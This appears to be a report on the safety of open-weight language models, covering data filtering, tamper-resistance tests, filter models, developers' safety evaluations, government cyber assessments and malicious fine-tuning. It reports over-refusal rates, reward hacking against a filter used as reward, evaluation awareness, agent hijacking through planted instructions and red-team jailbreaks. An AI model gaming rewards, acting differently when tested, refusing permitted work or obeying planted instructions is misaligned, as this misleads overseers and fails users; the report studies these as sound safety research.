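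The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword list caught. This was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final training phase that used higher-quality text. A weaker version used the classifier in that final phase and removed 4.96% of its documents. The classifier therefore judged nearly half of the documents the keyword list caught in that phase to be harmless, so filtering by keywords alone removes a lot of ordinary science.

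To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version that never showed the model the choices side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with the best post-training methods.

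The team saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests that included general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. However, the models were fairly weak and had no chat training, so the result is only weak evidence about subtler losses in a leading model.

### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. After up to 10,000 training steps, the models still performed worse than the unfiltered one. The best post-training safeguards failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid those safeguards, didn't restore any of the filtered knowledge.

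This is still a modest amount of training, about 0.06% of what the models originally received. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing costs less than $100 for anyone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would add little cost, and expect good data to be the main obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a truly dangerous dataset might need rarer expertise. The protection from filtering therefore depends largely on how hard the missing text is to find, which the experiment didn't measure.

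A much simpler way around filtering is to put the information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, because they could still understand facts they had not learned in training. A model connected to a search engine could find the information and use it in the same way, although its user could also search for it without the model.

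A post-training method called circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the supplied text. It trains the model so that only harmful material disrupts its internal processing. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but every combination failed when the team both trained the model further and supplied the text.

The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This helped little, and some of the models scored higher on the test afterwards.

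These results seem to conflict with Meta's reasons for leaving abusive text in Llama 2's pretraining data, and with the later 4chan experiment that partly supported those reasons. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works depends on what the developer wants to remove. A model can learn rudeness from many sources and needs no precise facts to be rude, but it learns a particular laboratory technique from only a few documents. If they are right, filtering is a poor way to prevent abuse or to make a model refuse, but a reasonable way to keep out specialist knowledge.

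### What the 2026 experiments added

Several teams have since tested filtering on other subjects, mostly with smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show dangerous abilities.

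The researchers compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. The second method catches fragments that a document filter misses. Such fragments can matter, as when the early language model GPT-2 picked up some French from snippets quoted in English pages. At the largest size, the model trained with whole documents removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained with only the medical words and phrases hidden did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers whose models are hundreds of times bigger than those tested.

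Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Removing whole documents may therefore cause false refusals that the developer has to fix in post-training.

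Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend with size in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using text on virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a programming language. They also showed that filtering depends on good labels. When half of the training data was unlabelled, the filtered model predicted the unwanted text as well as the unfiltered model did 85% of the way through its training.

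Their alternative trains a small removable module for each sensitive subject alongside the main model. Labelled text always updates its subject's module, and what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject tends to end up there too. With half the labels missing, removing the modules lowered the figure to 60%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method that also coped better with labelling errors. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the weights without the modules, but neither method has been shown to work at the scale of a leading model.

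Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. As with text, the effect grew with model size. But retraining on the missing proteins restored performance on viral sequences, and this cost $47 to $79 in computing for the largest model (3 billion parameters). For many biological models, the missing data is easier to get than a set of expert documents about weapons, so this result is a warning against relying on the data being scarce.

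In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. They removed the documents that were most medical, up to 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

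The table gives their results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The loss columns show the change from the unfiltered model, and a lower number means less damage to knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Unlearning here means training a finished model to forget a subject.

| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
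| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the filtering 20 times harder to undo and harmed performance on biology less than token filtering or unlearning did. For the smallest model, it made the filtering only 3 times harder to undo, so suppression also seems to work better in larger models. But 2 million tokens of retraining is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining well past that point, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

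The plain document filter's protection lasted for 100,000 tokens in this experiment, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models' protection lasted for hundreds of millions. But the two measures are quite different. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about them. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but not for estimating how long a released model's protection would last.

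### What developers do in practice

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The model card doesn't report how much text was removed or compare gpt-oss with an unfiltered version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's safety comes from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noticed the same lack of detail from other leading developers that mentioned filtering.

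*Position* (2026) points out that the same techniques can be used to censor, for example by using a keyword list to remove a historical event from the training data or a classifier to remove a viewpoint. If the filtered dataset is released without a list of what was removed, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. Publishing the full list would reveal any censorship, but it would also help others find the dangerous documents. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but held back the removed documents.

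### Training refusals to survive tampering

Filtering requires a new pretraining run, which few organisations can afford. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to strengthen the refusals in an existing model. Two such methods are circuit breaking and TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards withstand it.

Developers of defences against harmful training have tended to test them too leniently. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers reporting resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of such training, while outside testers undid the best defences within several hundred. Hossain's team built TamperBench to run the same tests on every defence. It covers nine kinds of tampering, searches for the most effective settings for each, and counts only results where the model keeps at least 90% of its score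 on a general knowledge test. The 90% rule matters because a damaged model may agree to a harmful request but be unable to give useful help.

The team tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every one of them reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. TAR did best of the five, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers. A developer would be unlikely to publish a model that had lost over half its knowledge score for such a small reduction in harmfulness.

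Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of tests while keeping the model useful. Some helped against much weaker tampering, where a defence called Booster, with better settings, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect against careless fine-tuning, but not against somebody who keeps trying. The test isn't fully independent, since one of its authors also helped create a defence it covers, though that defence did no better than most others.

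### How a filter model works

A filter model is usually a language model itself, often a small one, which its developer has trained to classify text.

To train a filter model, the developer starts with a written policy that lists the forbidden categories and describes what each includes and excludes. People or a stronger language model then label thousands of prompts and answers under this policy, and the developer fine-tunes the filter to reproduce the labels.

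The filter checks the prompt before the chat model receives it. If somebody asks for an email that tricks a colleague into sending her password, the filter can block the request immediately. Otherwise, the chat model writes an answer, and the filter checks the prompt and answer together. This second check catches harmful answers to prompts that look innocent, and it can also let through refusals of harmful prompts.

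Many filters give their verdict as a single word, so the operator can turn the probabilities of the two possible words into a score. If z is the number the model assigns to each word before converting it to a probability, then

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

With values of 1.5 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the score is 0.73. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would block the text, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would allow it.

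The right threshold depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 100 out of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless prompts, or 198. Over two thirds of the blocked prompts would be harmless. At 0.8, it might catch 75 harmful prompts but wrongly flag only 50 harmless ones. The first setting might suit a service for children, and the second a tool for novelists.

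### How the main filter models differ

The main published filters differ most in who writes the policy and which languages they cover.

| Filter model | Developer | Categories of harm | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 14 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 4 | English |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 13 | English |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 9 | 119 languages and dialects |
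| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Set by the operator's policy | Those that gpt-oss handles |

Meta's first Llama Guard, released in 2023, had six categories of unsafe content. Later versions added more, and Llama Guard 4 can also check images. WildGuard separately labels whether the chat model refused, which makes it useful for measuring false refusals. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and each operator can decide whether to block text with that label. Its categories include politically sensitive topics, which many operators outside China may not want to filter.

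With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator supplies a policy along with the text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model, but the reasoning makes each check take more time and compute. The filter also inherits gpt-oss's weaker performance in some languages. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 84.6% in French and 62.4% in Yoruba on a translated knowledge test.

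The accuracy figures that developers report for their filters are hard to compare, because a filter does best on a test whose labels follow its policy. Azime and colleagues gave Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and other filters the same prompts in ten African languages. Half of the prompts were meant to be safe and half unsafe, so random guessing would give an F1 score of about 50%. Nearly half of the filters scored no higher than the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which scored 53.1%. The 27-billion-parameter version did worse.

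Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other filters more often flagged harmless ones. An operator could partly correct either tendency by moving the filter's threshold, but only if its scores still separate safe prompts from unsafe ones in the prompt's language.

Specialised filters did worse than general chat models on this test. A 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%, so adaptation to the language seems to matter more here than training as a filter. Size mattered less, since a 270-million-parameter filter that Azime and colleagues fine-tuned on their own data performed about as well as some models 30 times larger. A small company could run such a filter cheaply.

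### Using a filter as a training reward

Developers can also use a filter model's labels to train a chat model with reinforcement learning. Alibaba did this with Qwen3Guard, rewarding the chat model for answers that the filter labelled safe.

If the label were the only reward, the chat model could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. Alibaba therefore also tried a combined reward that penalised both refusals and unsafe answers and used a separate reward model to score helpfulness.

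Reward hacking is a particular problem when the operator uses the same filter to train the chat model and to check the finished version. The model can learn to write harmful answers that the filter mislabels as safe, and the final check will then miss them. Using a different filter for that check would reduce the risk, at least where the two filters don't make the same mistakes.

### Who installs the filter

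Whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to install a filter. OpenAI tells companies that use gpt-oss that they may need to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products.

A bank that offers customers a chatbot has good reasons to run a filter model, since a harmful answer could lose it money and damage its reputation. But it also has to pay for the extra computing and deal with customers whose harmless questions the filter blocks. A hobbyist may never hear that filter models exist. Someone who wants harmful answers can leave the filter out or, as Maiwald and colleagues note, remove one that comes with the software.

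Some of developers' best safety figures, such as DeepSeek's and Meta's, measure a service with extra protections, so they may not apply when nobody installs a filter. A buyer comparing models needs to know whether the tests covered the weights alone.

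## The safety evaluations developers publish

Most developers test a model before release, in the form they plan to ship, and publish some of the results. They send the model a set of prompts, have people or another model judge the answers, and report the percentage that broke the rules. That percentage depends on the model, but also on how the developer chose the prompts and what the judges counted as harmful.

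### How Meta tested Llama 2

Meta tested Llama 2 with about 2,000 adversarial prompts, written to provoke a bad answer. Of these, 1,351 were single requests and 623 were conversations with several turns. Three people scored each answer from 5 (safe and very helpful) to 1 (a severe violation). Meta counted scores of 1 and 2 as violations and used the majority vote to decide whether an answer was a violation.

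The Llama 2 chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of the other models compared, including ChatGPT. A safe but unhelpful answer scored 3, which did not count as a violation, so a model could avoid violations by saying very little. Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, often answered in one or two sentences. Its violation rate was close to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but its average score was 3.88, against 4.45 for Llama 2.

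Llama 2 had the most violations in the unqualified advice category, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". The violation rate counts a missing disclaimer the same as instructions for a weapon, so two models with equal rates could differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

Meta warned that the results depended on a limited set of prompts, subjective guidelines and the individual raters. It also acknowledged that its content standards probably favoured its own models, which it had trained to meet them. The raters mostly agreed with each other, with agreement on Llama 2's answers averaging 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied Meta's guidelines consistently, but another company's guidelines might have produced a different ranking.

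### What the red team found

Meta also had more than 350 people try to get harmful responses from the models. They included employees, contractors and specialists in subjects such as election fraud and civil rights. The testers often got past an early model's refusals by asking for a song or a story, or by phrasing a harmful request in positive language. Some early versions called a request inappropriate but still fulfilled it.

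Meta used these conversations to train later versions, and measured progress by how many successful attacks each tester found per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45. At the lower rate, a tester working an eight-hour day would still find three or four. Some of the fall may have come from testers running out of ideas, since the measure depends on their skill as well as on the model.

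On average, each new version of Meta's model resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier red-team exercises. Meta had trained on data from those exercises, so the result shows that Meta could fix known faults, not that the model would resist new attacks. The red team also targeted only English answers, although some of its prompts were in other languages.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

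Meta supplemented the human ratings with public benchmarks, which are cheaper and easier for outsiders to repeat. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. Chat training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 50.2% to 64.1%, while ChatGPT scored 78.5%.

On ToxiGen, the test of hateful statements, every size of chat model scored between 0.00% and 0.02%. Scores this close to zero can no longer show which model is safer or whether the next version has improved. ToxiGen also covers only one kind of harm, so a model could score zero and still write a phishing email.

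### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose a model gave no forbidden answers to 2,000 independent prompts. Its true violation rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily be missing from a sample of that size. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{2000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.0015$$

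A test that finds no violations in 2,000 prompts is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce 1,500 violations. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts tested.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often reword the same idea several times. If the 2,000 prompts were 200 ideas with ten wordings each, a model that handled one wording would probably handle the other nine, and the limit would be closer to 1.5%. The limit is also higher for a single subject, because fewer prompts test it. If only 100 of the prompts were about weapons, a model could pass them all and still have a violation rate as high as about 3% on that subject.

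### Why adversarial prompts don't represent ordinary use

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Developers choose adversarial prompts because ordinary ones rarely draw out a harmful answer, so a random sample of real conversations would need to be very large to reveal much. The violation rate therefore doesn't measure the share of harmful answers an ordinary user would see. If a model fails on 4% of adversarial prompts, and one real prompt in 1,000 is that adversarial, those prompts would produce about 40 harmful answers per million real prompts.

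The same rate can greatly understate the risk from a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good attacker learns from each failure. Someone with a local copy can also automate the attempts, with no provider to notice them and close the account.

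### Llama 3's two error rates

Meta reported Llama 3's violation rates and false refusal rates together. Its internal tests used over 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, some adversarial and some borderline.

Meta also measured the effect of its filter model, Llama Guard 3. When the filter checked English prompts and answers, the violation rate fell by 86% and the false refusal rate rose by 102%. These are relative changes, so a model that started with a 5% violation rate and a 3% false refusal rate would end up at 0.7% and about 6%.

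Meta kept its test prompts private and acknowledged that outsiders couldn't reproduce the figures. It therefore didn't name the competing models it compared Llama 3 with, so readers couldn't check whether it had chosen weak ones.

### Testing whether the model helps people

A violation rate shows how often a model gives forbidden answers, but not whether those answers would help anyone do harm. Meta ran two studies with volunteers to test whether Llama 3's answers would help people do harm.

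In the first, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet. They then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model.

In the second, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success. Again, Meta found no significant improvement.

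These studies come closer to measuring real danger than a list of prompts does, but they were small. If about half of the 31 novices completed a given stage of the hacking challenge without help, and the two attempts were independent, chance alone could shift the difference in completion rates by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The study could therefore have missed a moderate benefit. Volunteers may also have learned from the first challenge. That would have made the model look more helpful than it was, so the lack of improvement is slightly more convincing.

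Both results apply to a model from 2024. By 2026, Meta could no longer rule out that its newest model would help with chemical or biological attacks.

### Testing whether the model follows the right instructions

OpenAI ran separate tests of whether gpt-oss produces forbidden content and how well it ranks instructions, and found that it was weak at ranking instructions. A company building a customer service tool needs to know about that weakness, and a violation rate alone would not have revealed it.

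Instruction tests are also easier to judge. A program can check whether the model revealed a password or printed "access granted", whereas reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer on drug doses is harmful. But the tests cover only the kinds of conflict OpenAI thought to include. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss further to make it harmful and then tested it, a step few developers take.

### Muse Spark's safety report

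Meta's April 2026 report on the hosted model Muse Spark covers much more than the company's Llama 2 tests did. It assesses three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and loss of control, which includes a model undermining the tests or monitoring meant to keep it in check. It also covers resistance to jailbreaks, honesty, and content that Meta's ordinary safety policy forbids.

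Meta judged the cyber and loss-of-control risks to be moderate or lower, but concluded that without safeguards the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Before launch, Meta added refusals on dangerous topics, ways to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. Only the refusals could be included in a download, because the other two depend on Meta seeing the conversations.

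One set of tests covered the difficult steps that often stop people from making such weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical steps and 50.0 on the biological ones. The best of three open models scored 53.3 and 56.3. This suggests that comparable knowledge was already available for download, at least in biology. Meta called the three models only A, B and C, so readers can't identify the best one.

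For ordinary content safety, Meta adapted StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, to measure violations of its own policy. Muse Spark did about as well as GPT-5.4 when the attacker had one turn, but worse when an attacking model could adapt over several turns. An outside team of human testers found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI service before launch.

The report also covers agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every row.

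| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Harmless tasks refused (AgentHarm) | 6.8 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 6.9 |
| Attacks through planted instructions that worked (AgentDojo) | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Harmless cyber security requests refused | 11.0 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.4 |

The first two rows show why paired rates are useful. Claude carried out the fewest harmful tasks but refused a fifth of the harmless ones, while Muse Spark did nearly the reverse. But in the last row, Muse Spark refused more harmless requests than any other model. A model can be too permissive in one setting and too cautious in another, so a single false refusal rate can't describe both.

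Meta argued that the agent results mattered less at launch because Meta AI didn't yet let the model use the outside tools that most of these attacks require. A company that downloads an open version and connects it to its email system doesn't have that protection.

Some of the report's other comparisons are inexact. Muse Spark attempted all 40 hacking challenges in a test called Cybench. Meta compared its result with Anthropic's published score for Claude, which covers only 37 of them. Meta left Claude out of several chemistry and biology tests because it refused to answer too many of the questions.

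### When the model recognises a test

Safety testing relies on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Muse Spark before launch. According to Meta, Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that Muse Spark's output often mentioned that the model might be in a test.

Meta found an effect on behaviour in three evaluations. None of them concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch, and most were external tests with publicly available materials, some of which may have been in the model's training data. On Meta's private tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, which is some reassurance about the most important results.

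However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In a separate test of whether models could identify an evaluation when prompted to, Muse Spark scored 42.9, GPT-5.4 scored 43.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out. Adding prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because if a model refuses harmful requests only when it suspects a test, even 2,000 safe answers provide little evidence about its behaviour outside tests.

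### How the US government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST calls it CAISSI in its latest notices. It has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including some whose developers published few or no safety results.

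CAISI published its newest assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic. CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), describes in detail how the centre tests such models. Z.ai is the name Zhipu uses outside China.

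CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. To compare overall ability, it combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and the predicted chance of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

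The table shows some of the scores behind this comparison, where higher means more capable.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
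| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

The Chinese models nearly matched the American ones on GPQA, which is public, but were far behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. That could mean developers trained on material resembling the public questions, though the two tests also measure very different skills.

CAISI placed GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same on its own short cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it placed GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.5.

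### What the safeguard tests found

To test refusals, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It sent them as they were, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a test that counted only compliance could have overstated how much the jailbreaks helped an attacker.

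CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to build a working attack over as many as 300 steps. Nothing in the tasks was openly malicious, and the model never refused. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a true refusal rate of up to 26%, but the result still shows that the model would usually help. A developer that tested only single requests with obvious bad intent would have missed this.

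GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. It also resisted hijacking well, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

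### The tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. A separate CAISI report that month had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between reports may reflect the setup rather than the models. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average.

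The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected companies but not to well-defended ones. Kimi's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this.

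The finding that Kimi was well behind was soon out of date. In December 2026, the UK institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model with restricted access, on the institute's new simulated networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that the testers didn't need a jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42.

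### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

The main problem with the GLM-5.2 safeguard results is that CAISI compared different kinds of product. It tested Claude and GPT-5.5 with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, but tested the Chinese models without added filters, which CAISI says is how people would encounter them if they hosted the models themselves. The comparison is useful to a company choosing between paying for Claude and running GLM-5.2 without a filter. But it can't show whose training produced better refusals, because some of the American models' refusals may have come from the filters.

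CAISI could have separated the two effects by also running the refusal tests on the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, which it already had and used to measure the models' abilities. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would have made a closer comparison. CAISI didn't test Zhipu's hosted service and notes that results there might differ.

The safeguard tests also don't measure false refusals. Security teams build attacks from known flaws to check their own systems, so a model that declined every ExploitBench task would fail some legitimate users. GLM-5.2 helped with all ten tasks, a finding that doesn't depend on any comparison, but whether it should have refused them is partly a policy question.

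Another weakness of the joint Kimi assessment is that it didn't name the American models it used for comparison. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that Kimi scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the unnamed top American models. The best American score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report was 57.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the average probably includes a stronger model. Readers can't tell whether that model was publicly available at the time.

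CAISI also has a political context. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That is a reason to look closely at which comparisons the centre chooses, but not a good reason to dismiss its measurements, especially since the GLM-5.2 report includes results that favour the Chinese model and the British institute reached similar conclusions about the model's cyber abilities.

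Anthropic's post on GLM-5.3 warrants more caution because Anthropic sells a competing product. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on "safeguarded Claude models". This is again a comparison between an open model and a protected service. The high success rates still matter to anyone planning to deploy GLM-5.3 without a filter.

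### How unevenly developers report

Open-weight developers vary widely in how much they disclose besides the weights. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and AI21 Labs scored 66, but DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18) scored below the average of about 41 for all 13 companies.

The index is only an indirect guide to safety reporting, because many of its criteria concern other subjects, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. It also predates Muse Spark's long safety report and didn't score Moonshot or Zhipu.

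The gap in safety reporting is clearer for individual models. At release, Zhipu described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found that the company had reported no results for cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Companies considering GLM-5.2 therefore had to wait for outside tests, which came out about a month after the weights.

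## Testing what a modified model could do

Testing a model as shipped can understate the risk of releasing its weights, because someone else may make a more dangerous version by training it further. OpenAI tried to build and measure the most dangerous version of gpt-oss before releasing the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning.

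### What refusals hide

One of OpenAI's biology tests uses long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than the experts. This later score is much closer to what a determined attacker could get from the weights, since the first mainly reflects refusals.

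The difference seems to be greater for larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared safeguarded and modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous biochemical and cyber abilities grew with model size, plausibly because smaller models have less knowledge of dangerous subjects for refusals to withhold. A good result for the smallest model in a family is therefore weak evidence about the largest.

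The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most users lack both the skill and the motive to remove safeguards, but a few highly motivated attackers are enough to cause concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that any worst-case assessment of open weights must include analysis under malicious fine-tuning.

### How OpenAI set up the test

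OpenAI used a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model. It first made the model almost never refuse, and found it could do this without reducing the model's general abilities. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible, once in biology and once in cybersecurity.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. It published only a general description of the training and kept the modified weights private.

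The decision to release gpt-oss raised the questions of whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework and whether the release would advance what open models could already do. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues asked how gpt-oss compared with existing models, how much they could raise its scores with further training, and how easily others could do the same. OpenAI made the final judgement about risk separately, taking other evidence into account.

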